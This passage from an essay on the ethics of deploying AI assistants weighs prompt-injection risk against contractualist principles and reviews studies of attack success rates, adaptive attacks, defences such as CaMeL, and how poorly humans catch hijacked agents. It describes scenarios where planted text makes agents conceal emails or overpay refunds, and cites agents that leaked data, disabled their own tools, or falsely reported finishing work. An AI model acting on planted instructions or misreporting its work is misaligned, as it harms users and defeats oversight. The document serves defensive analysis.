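A better filter may not help much with this. If it halves p to 0.25%, the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts falls from five to two and a half, but the chance of at least one success falls only to about 92%. The filter is a real improvement when each success harms one customer, because it halves the expected number of victims. If a single success exposes a database of everybody's records, however, those records are still very likely to be exposed, and the deployer would do better to remove the assistant's access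 to the database.

The formula also makes Endörfer's threshold more exact. Endörfer says that harm is foreseeable when each of n people faces a risk of roughly 1 in n, and treats this as equivalent to a near-certainty of at least one victim. But when n is large, that risk gives only about a 63% chance that anyone is hurt. If foreseeable harm must be nearly certain, the invented bank's 2% a year falls far short. But contractualists assess principles for everyone to follow, and a principle that lets this bank go ahead also lets similar banks do so. Each bank will probably avoid such a loss in a given year, but among 200 banks with independent risks, the chance that at least one suffers it is about 98%.

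Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Sending the same failed text a thousand times is closer to making one attempt than a thousand. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure may do better with every try. Once a wording works, other people can copy it and may keep succeeding until the deployer blocks it. We therefore can't predict what will happen to a particular bank just by putting a measured success rate into the formula.

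Defences can also fail together. Hansson gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One fire or one maintenance mistake could destroy all three, so multiplying their chances of failure to get one in a billion would underestimate the risk. A deployer that guards its language model with a second language model, and uses a third to check the output, may have the same problem, since wording that manipulates one model may also work on the others. A fixed limit on payments is a more independent barrier because it applies whatever the wording.

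The arguments so far concern victims nobody can identify in advance, but the position changes when a deployer learns that a particular attack is working. Frances Kamm compares a city that lets its ambulances speed, knowing that this will save more people than it kills, with one that also forbids the drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see. Many people accept the speeding but reject the ban on braking. Similarly, the general benefits of a bank's assistant might justify launching it, but they don't justify leaving it running unchanged while a known attack continues to harm customers.

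### Whether a warning counts as consent

Society in general cannot require actual consent from everyone exposed to a risk, because, as Hansson points out, any resident could then veto all driving in the town. But a bank knows who its customers are and makes them accept terms of use, so it might seem to have their consent to the risk and to avoid these difficulties, at least where they are concerned.

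Clicking "accept" is poor evidence that a customer has agreed to this risk. Few customers will have read the terms, and those who have may still not know that a stranger's payment reference can change what the assistant tells them. Customers also can't negotiate the terms. The terms may affect who has to pay afterwards, which is for the courts to decide, but accepting terms that say AI can make mistakes hardly amounts to agreeing to be deceived in the bank's own app.

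Scanlon has a more useful account of what a warning does. In one of his examples, city officials have to remove hazardous waste, and the work will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of anyone nearby. Leaving the waste would be more dangerous, and evacuating the city isn't feasible. The officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors. A resident who climbs over the barrier out of curiosity can't complain that the officials wronged him. Scanlon's explanation is that people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their choices, and the officials did enough to make that possible. He rejects the idea that the resident forfeited a right by choosing badly.

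On this view, a deployer doesn't have to prove that each user consciously agreed. Someone who forgets to collect their theatre tickets on time misses the performance through their own fault, even though they never decided to miss it. A user who ignores a clear, convenient setting that stops the assistant from reading strangers' text might be in the same position.

But the officials in the example could rely on the warning because they had a strong reason to move the waste, had reduced the danger, and gave people an instruction they could follow, which was to stay indoors. Telling customers of the invented bank to check the assistant's answers carefully is much less helpful, because they would have to check them against information the assistant has just misreported. A warning does more when customers can switch off the risky feature and still bank normally, but it does almost nothing if the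 bank has closed its telephone line and the assistant is the only way to get help.

Deployers have reason to disclose a flaw even if warnings frighten people or some users will respond to them foolishly. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem. Suppose the officials know that fewer people will be hurt if they remove the waste in secret, since nobody will be curious enough to climb the barrier. Most contractualists still think the officials should issue the warning. Everyone has reason to object to officials who hide important information because they think the public can't handle it. A bank's customers have the same objection if it hides the flaw, although the bank needn't publish the exact wording of an attack.

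Many users can't judge the risk even when they have the information. Hansson writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk of using a complex technology. A customer who reads that an assistant resists 99% of attacks can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough. Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, describe people as at ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about a system and that person may fail in their responsibilities towards them. A bank's customers depend on the bank in this way, but it can still tell them the worst its assistant could do. Most people can use a statement like "It can see your payments but can't make any", and the bank can design the assistant so that the statement is true.

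### People who were never asked

Settings and warnings don't help the landlord or therapist whose name appears in a customer's transactions. The customer can't consent for them, and they usually don't know the assistant exists. If their actual consent were necessary, no bank could let a model read a transaction history, and no accountant could use a model to sort invoices.

Contractualists discuss people in this position using the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, never flies and wants nothing to do with aeroplanes. Debris falls from an aeroplane and injures him. Jeb couldn't have avoided the risk, and he got nothing in return for bearing it.

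One reply to Jeb is that he benefits from living in a society where people, including him, are free to pursue their own plans at some small risk to each other. Hansson similarly proposes that a person's right not to be exposed to risk can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers may put each other at some risk because they all benefit from being allowed to drive. The therapist may well use an assistant that reads other people's names too, which would make the exchange roughly fair. It is less fair to someone who avoids such tools, or who has more to lose than most if their payments become known.

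This reply also covers only the risk that the benefit requires. If an assistant can answer questions about grocery bills without seeing the name of the customer's therapist, the therapist's clients gain nothing from letting it see that name. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk when a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. This principle is more demanding than Hand's formula, because a precaution can still be required when its burden is slightly greater than the expected loss it prevents.

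Jeb is also owed something after the accident. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live under flight paths, that each has a one in a million chance of injury, and that $500,000 would fully make up for it. The airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or they could give everybody 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The two offers have the same expected value, so a purely ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the promise. Endörfer calls this callous, which seems right. A bank that says its free assistant has already compensated its customers is making the second offer. The landlord and the therapist haven't received any compensation, even in advance.

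Payment doesn't make every risk acceptable. Someone who fires a partly loaded revolver at strangers' legs does wrong even if they pay every medical bill, so reasonable care has to come before compensation. Money can replace stolen savings, but it can't repair some harms, such as an employer learning of a leaked diagnosis. Endörfer's view becomes strict again for such harms, and allows a foreseeable risk of them only if taking it prevents comparable harms to more people, as when ambulances that run red lights save more lives than they take. A hospital might be able to justify an assistant that spots emergencies in patients' messages this way, but it would be harder to justify one that tidies up appointment letters.

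### The case for deploying anyway

Withholding a flawed system needs a justification, just as deploying one does. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against risk would require "drastic restrictions on our freedom of action". Scanlon, too, allows that people who would benefit from a project may have good reason to object to a stricter standard of care. Customers who can't read small print, or who have to wait an hour on the phone to find out whether their rent has gone through, have a personal complaint against a bank that refuses to offer an assistant. The strength of that complaint depends on how well the assistant works and what else the bank could provide.

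Human staff can be deceived too. Criminals deceived bank clerks by telephone, by letter and in person long before banks had AI assistants, and nobody concludes that it is wrong to employ clerks. The argument goes that if an assistant is fooled no more often than the person who would otherwise do the job, replacing that person imposes no new risk and the customer has no grounds for complaint.

The comparison holds in some ways. A deployer shouldn't have to show that its assistant is perfect when none of the alternatives are. The comparison also suggests sensible precautions. Employers know that clerks can be fooled, so they limit how much a clerk can pay out and require a second signature for large sums. On this comparison, a company that gives an assistant more authority than it would give a new clerk should explain why.

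The comparison with a human clerk fails on scale and speed. A clerk speaks to perhaps a few dozen customers a day, while an assistant may answer thousands at once and finish before anyone has questioned the first odd request. An attacker with an ordinary account at the bank can also rehearse by trying one wording after another on their own assistant, whereas a clerk who has heard four strange stories from the same caller is likely to become suspicious and tell a colleague.

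The largest difference from human clerks is that copies of one model tend to fail together. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 0.5% chance of falling for a certain letter, about five will be deceived, and far more than that is very unlikely. Now suppose, for simplicity, that a planted text works either in all of 1,000 conversations with the same model or in none. If the chance that it works is 0.5%, the average is again five, but the only possible outcomes are no victims and a thousand. Actual models lie between these extremes because their answers vary from one run to the next.

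Hand's formula gives the same result in both cases because the expected loss is the same, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. The bank can easily compensate five customers, but it may be unable to cover a loss that reaches everyone at once, and then the promise that made the risk acceptable is worth little. Tomi Francis argues on more general grounds that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few.

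It also matters who is deciding. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes an individual user from a designer or regulator who controls the choices of many artificial agents at once. A user might reasonably be cautious about a gamble that a designer would take every time, because over many such gambles the good and bad results almost certainly average out in the designer's favour. But this holds only if the results are largely independent. A provider whose model runs in thousands of applications has some reason to be more cautious than any one of its customers, since the same injected wording might work in a large share of those applications.

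Shared design also makes it easier to respond to an attack. A bank that discovers a trick that works on its assistant can withdraw a permission from every copy that afternoon, whereas if the trick worked on its clerks, it would have to retrain them all, and some would forget. A deployer can fairly count this in favour of the assistant, but only if it is watching closely enough to notice the attack and someone has the authority to switch the feature off. Otherwise it is in much the same position as the owner of the Anna C, a barge that was sinking within reach of two tugs with pumps while nobody was aboard to call them.

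## Experiments on AI systems: how often attacks succeed and what defences achieve

To judge whether a bank took reasonable care in deploying an AI assistant, we need to know how well the available defences work. If a cheap filter stopped nearly every planted instruction, leaving it out would be negligent. If nothing worked, the bank could only restrict what the assistant can do or decide not to launch it. Some of this knowledge comes from controlled experiments. Researchers plant instructions in emails, web pages or records, give a model an ordinary task, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

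### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

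Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The participant could write one part of the material the agent was about to read. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the participant, writing inside a marketing message, had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 34 of the scenarios, the attempt also failed if a second check found that the agent's visible reply revealed the attack. It is hardest to blame the user when the reply conceals the attack, because a normal-looking summary gives them no reason to investigate.

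Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four from a trial round, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model continued at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

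Anthropic proposed the competition and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, so its model's first place warrants scrutiny. The website hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, which makes it hard to see how anyone could have favoured Claude.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a stranger sending two cents to a bank customer knows much less. The organisers also asked providers to switch off the extra filters that some normally run alongside their models.

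In other ways the rates understate the risk. An attack that did harm but left a trace in the reply usually didn't count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. The figures also average over everyone who took part, including beginners and people trying out a first draft, although a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Skilled attackers are the greater concern for a bank. The 0.5% is best read as a measure of how Opus 4.5 compared with other models under the same conditions.

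There is only weak evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a correlation of −0.31. The more capable models failed a little less often, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation, and with so few models the pattern could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, the larger models did resist better. The researchers think that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are. If they are right, a provider can't excuse a vulnerable model by saying that the technology isn't ready, because a competitor with similar technology has done much better.

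The competition also showed that models from different companies can be vulnerable to the same attacks. The researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten only the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. One family of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

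### Where the rates stand at the end of 2026

Newer models have replaced all 13. In the study's follow-up tests, the old attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued testing, and developers now use the competition's attacks to test models before release. The table of contents of the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open model released in November, lists an evaluation on the Arena and a separate public challenge with bounties.

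Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which accompany new models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI measured a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.77% for attacks arriving through tools and outside content. The two smaller models in the same family had slightly lower rates for attacks through tools and outside content, at 3.32% and 2.94%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as significantly more robust than Sol. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark run by Gray Swan.

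These tests differ from one developer to the next, so their results can't be ranked against each other. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests current models on the same set of office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the danger is real, and it designed the attacks to beat the newest models. Its figures are therefore worth following up but not conclusive. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% on Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% on GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for the last two are around four percentage points, too wide to show which is better. The highest success rate was 91.4%, on Grok 4.5.

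In PromptArmor's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a third of cases and its successor, Astra, in about one in thirteen, which fits what OpenAI says about Astra. But Sol's 33.3% is almost nine times the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for the same model. Both figures could be right, because PromptArmor and OpenAI tried different attacks on different tasks. Results for Anthropic's Opus 5 also varied between tests. With Anthropic's safeguards on, it resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but it failed 10.0% of the time in PromptArmor's office tasks.

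The best current models probably resist a large majority of attempted attacks, including fairly determined ones. They resist more than the best models of a year ago did, but no single percentage describes how safe any of them is.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Companies that sell filters usually test them on a collection of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of a particular defence, and defences have tended to perform much worse against such attacks than their inventors reported.

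The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tuning their attacks to each one. For most of these defences, the attack success rate reported earlier was near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Dziemian and colleagues cite this work to explain why a fixed benchmark goes out of date so quickly.

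Google DeepMind had reached a similar view that May in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). According to SecurityBrief's summary, the defences it tried made basic attacks considerably less successful but worked less well once the attacks adapted. Google then used such attacks in training Gemini 2.5. SecurityWeek reports that one automated attack, which keeps revising its text until it works, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The improvement makes the attacker's work harder, but this attack still succeeded more than half the time.

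Attackers can succeed through persistence as well as ingenuity. In February 2026 Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, a model since replaced, by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

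If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' success rate would have passed 98% after 20 tries. It hadn't reached 80% after 200, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others. This is mildly good news for deployers, because it suggests that some uses of a model are sturdy and that testing can help to find them. But an average over many uses could conceal one that nearly always fails.

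These results affect what counts as a reasonable precaution. A bank that buys a filter because of its 99% detection rate knows only how well it handles attacks that were already known. The bunq test showed the same problem on a small scale, as the filters caught Blue41's crude text but missed the revised version. Filters are still worth having because they cost little and stop attackers who make little effort, who may be the majority. But a deployer that relies on one should ask whether its testers were able to revise their failed attacks and try again.

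### Limiting what a manipulated system can do

The alternative, which David C and Microsoft both recommend, is to design the software so that a successful attack does limited damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six ways of doing this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything from outside, so an email can affect what a reply contains but can't add steps to the plan.

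CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the most developed version of the idea. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to pay an electricity bill that has arrived by email. One model sees only the customer's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and pay it. A second model reads the email and returns the amount, but it has no tools, so it can't do anything else. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source. Before any money moves, the software checks the labels against a fixed rule, which might require that the account number come from the customer's saved payees, not from an email.

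A planted sentence can still make the second model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a transfer to a stranger, because the model that wrote the program never received the sentence. This protection holds however persuasive the wording is, whereas filters are weak against persuasive wording. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent with this defence completed 77% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended one. Many deployers would accept that reduction.

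On other tasks the drawbacks are far greater. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on five models in 90 cases where the attacker corrupts the task the agent is already doing, rather than giving it a different one. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer submits evidence claiming that the correct amount is $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer still settles the dispute with the expected tool, but overpays.

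Zhang and colleagues count planted content as an attack whenever it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. This definition is wider than the usual one and includes text that contains no command, like the restaurant listing with the false temperature. Their results, averaged over the five models, were as follows.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
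|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off text that comes from tools | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | Removes text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools with automatically written policies | 15.4% | 74.9% |
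| ARGUS | Allows an action only if the request or unsuspicious content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, but the agent finished only about one in seven ordinary tasks. This must account for part of the low attack success rate, because an agent that rarely completes refunds has few chances to overpay one. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for CaMeL themselves, and different rules might have let more legitimate work through. Still, the cases show that the method struggles when the agent has to learn the right amount or recipient from records as it works, which happens often, because CaMeL treats what the agent reads along the way as untrusted.

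The cheaper defences were weaker against attacks that resembled ordinary business. DRIFT's isolation step reduced the success rate of attacks that simply stated a new goal to 2.4%, but false claims about the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time because they read like ordinary business information. Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked fewer than one in ten of the harmful actions that Zhang and colleagues recorded for two of the models. An inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one, so a policy about which tools the agent may use would not block it.

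Researchers are trying to close the gap. Foerster and colleagues (2026) have adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer screen. AuthGraph, a 2026 proposal, checks whether each value in an action came from a source that the user's request authorised. Zhang and colleagues recommend something close to this after their own tests. In the refund case, software would accept an amount only from the order record, whatever the buyer had written. A competent integrator could build that rule today for such a narrow task, without any new research.

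I think the cost in usefulness is the crux of the ethical question here.

A deployer whose assistant performs a few fixed tasks can separate reading from acting with little loss of function, so it has no good excuse for not doing so. The same separation would remove most of the value of an agent meant to handle whatever arrives in an inbox. Hand's formula may excuse that agent's deployer from separating the two, but not from less burdensome precautions such as a cap on payments.

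### Agents with real tools and few limits

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested six agents with hardly any such limits. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and a shared chat server, and could run any command on their own virtual machines. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

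This exploratory study describes eleven cases chosen for what they reveal and gives no success rates, so it can show that a failure is possible but not that it is common. Most of the manipulation came from people who didn't own the agents but addressed them directly, which is a little different from hiding text in a document. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request to help fake the sender of an email.

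In one case, someone who wasn't the owner asked an agent to keep a secret, and the agent disabled its own email client without reliably establishing that the secret was gone. In another, an agent refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it. A third agent stored a link to a document that an outsider could keep editing, and later passed the link to another agent without being asked. Several agents reported finishing a job when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

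Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault in the email case lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set up no access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent unrestricted command access, or the provider whose training left it open to this kind of pressure. They leave the question open, but suggest that such agents can produce outcomes for which no single person can reasonably claim responsibility.

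That conclusion seems hasty for the cases with one agent. Somebody chose to let the agent run any command and to let strangers talk to it, and could easily have foreseen trouble from both choices. In an ordinary company, that person would have had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Here, the choices were made by researchers looking for trouble in a sealed-off laboratory, so nobody did anything wrong. The worry is better founded when one agent's output sets off another's, since the two agents may belong to different organisations, and each owner may not know what the other has allowed.

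The false reports matter because the deployer owes people an explanation after a hijacking, and it can't give an honest one if its only record is the agent's own account of what it did.

### What a deployer can be expected to do

Choosing a more resistant model is the easiest precaution to justify. If one model resists attacks several times better than another at a similar price, a deployer needs a reason to let the weaker one read text from untrusted sources. The same applies to keeping an older model when a more resistant version is available, although the new version needs its own testing before anyone relies on it.

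A small firm can't build CaMeL, but it can apply the "Rule of Two", which Meta published in 2025. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of three things: exposure to untrustworthy text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. For example, a shop's chatbot that reads customers' messages and looks up their orders shouldn't also be able to send email to any address. The rule takes an afternoon to apply, but it is crude, and an agent with only two of the three can still mislead its user.

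A bank should do more. It can afford to hire people to attack the finished application, with its real data and tools, and to let them adapt over many attempts. It can also keep logs that the agent can't alter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that builders and deployers should at least say what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures remain. This is a modest demand, and an organisation that can't meet it probably doesn't understand its system well enough to launch it. A shop that buys a finished product can't test it this way itself, but it can ask the integrator for test results and count a refusal against the product.

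A deployer can't rely on a low published attack success rate alone, because benchmarks leave out some kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classified the attacks in nine widely used benchmarks by properties such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of the range, and 13% of the possible pairs of properties appeared in none of the nine. When the researchers altered 40 existing test cases to fill such gaps, some attacks succeeded that hadn't before. An assistant with long-term memory could do well on every benchmark that doesn't test attacks on memory and still be easy to corrupt.

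Even if an assistant resists all 129 attacks in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the attacks are independent and representative of those it will meet. That limit may not hold for real attackers, who don't choose their attacks at random from a test set. Over thousands of messages a day, even a low success rate can produce regular failures, though the number depends on how much of what the assistant reads contains planted instructions.

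For these reasons, a deployer can more easily justify a promise about what its system can't do than a claim about a success rate. But even an assistant that can't move money might show a customer a false message, and the outcome then depends on whether the customer believes it.

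## Experiments with people: whether users and overseers can catch a hijacked system

Companies often deal with the risk of a hijacked assistant by having a person check it. The assistant asks the user before it sends an email or makes a payment, an employee reviews its work, or a notice tells customers to verify its answers. If the check fails, it is fair to blame the person who was supposed to make it only if they could have done what the company expected. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something they are unable to do, and usually trace it to Kant.

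Ability comes in degrees, so the principle is rarely clear-cut to apply. A customer who would spot a false message one time in ten isn't strictly unable to spot it. But if nine in ten reasonably careful people would miss the message, an organisation can't fairly make it customers' duty to catch it, and would be unwise to rely on them for protection.

People also tend to think that an inability doesn't excuse the person who caused it. In *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions* (2016), Chituc, Henne and colleagues found that most participants thought a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep, but only if the inability was his own fault. A user who never had the means to detect a hijacking therefore has a better excuse than a bank that can't detect one because it chose not to keep records.

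### Using a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when the agent helping them is working against them. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI with university degrees. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and answering email. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security, and later asked them whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

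Different groups received different warnings. Among people who got a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could describe what had gone wrong. The share who noticed something was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work until the user acknowledged it. Before starting, 75.3% of all participants felt confident they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident ones noticed no more than the rest.

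The exact percentages are uncertain. Li and colleagues say they divided participants almost equally between the three warnings, but their tables show 183 people with the opening notice and 60 with each of the others. They also present the percentages as shares of participants, but elsewhere report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, so the lower figures may be shares of tasks. They counted "unsure" as noticing. The study describes no comparison group with an uncompromised agent, so some participants who noticed something might have found fault with any agent's work. Even by the higher count, nearly three-quarters of participants noticed nothing.

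The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share of people who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. For email the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%, and for travel options from 7.9% to 15%. If the 60 people who got this alert were spread evenly, about 20 did each task, so 15% is three people. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so outside an experiment a deployer would need software that could detect suspicious output. Bunq's filters failed to flag Blue41's revised text.

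Alerts could also backfire. Users who saw one and still missed the attack often trusted AI more afterwards, and some said this was because the warnings made them feel safer. Only 24% of the people who got the notice at the start reported noticing it. It therefore did little to give people a real chance to protect themselves, which Scanlon thinks is the purpose of a warning.

Li and colleagues recommend a sceptical "security mindset", partly because participants who trusted the agent less during a task were more likely to notice a problem (23% against 7%). But participants rated their trust after finishing the task, when those who had seen something odd had good reason to trust the agent less, so the figures can't show that telling people to be sceptical would help.

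### Approving one request after another

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests. Users are more selective about the agent's plans for its work, rejecting 39% of them.

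Most requests are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them isn't necessarily careless. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

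The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own company's database was at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were meant to look dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a request look routine.

An automated check stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Human reviewers stopped only six of the commands that it let through, so 110 would have got past the two combined.

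Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. That change also lets its agent work longer without interruption, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want human approval to look weak. It also reports that among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different kinds of work. The experiment with the testers is better evidence, because each dangerous command went to both a person and the automated check.

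If the provider's software approves commands in place of the user, the provider can't easily say later that the user authorised them. But Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which leaves users responsible for catching the most damaging mistakes.

### Checking work that looks right

A permission request at least shows users what they have to judge. Faults in finished work can be harder to find, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. The silent defects were ordinary bugs, not attacks,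 but a hijacked agent may also hand over work that looks finished.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required checks, but often it couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't show this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the bill should come to zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

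This makes it harder to blame a user for not checking properly, since someone can make an honest effort and still not know what to look for. More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In the study by Li and colleagues, people with technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than others did, but the gap could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, the two findings are compatible, because knowing how to program helps someone find a bug once they suspect one but may not make them suspect the agent.

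Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving users final approval isn't enough to make their responsibility meaningful. Their evidence comes from short tasks with planted bugs, where participants resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Real projects are usually longer and harder to understand, so the problem may be worse outside the laboratory.

Interviews suggest that experienced developers rely on much the same signs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many assumed that it had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed its output for anything odd. They also tended to trust it on unfamiliar work, where they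 were least able to catch mistakes.

The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and covered mostly small tasks, and they can't show how many errors the habits let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Some developers checked strictly when the stakes were high, and one approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Others did much of their oversight before the agent started, listing things it must never delete or dividing the work into pieces small enough to test. If the software enforces a ban on deleting certain files, the ban still works when nobody is paying attention.

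### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found more encouraging results for supervision. They built 16 websites, each with a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. These designs aren't prompt injections, but they are also meant to turn an agent against its user's interests. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent.

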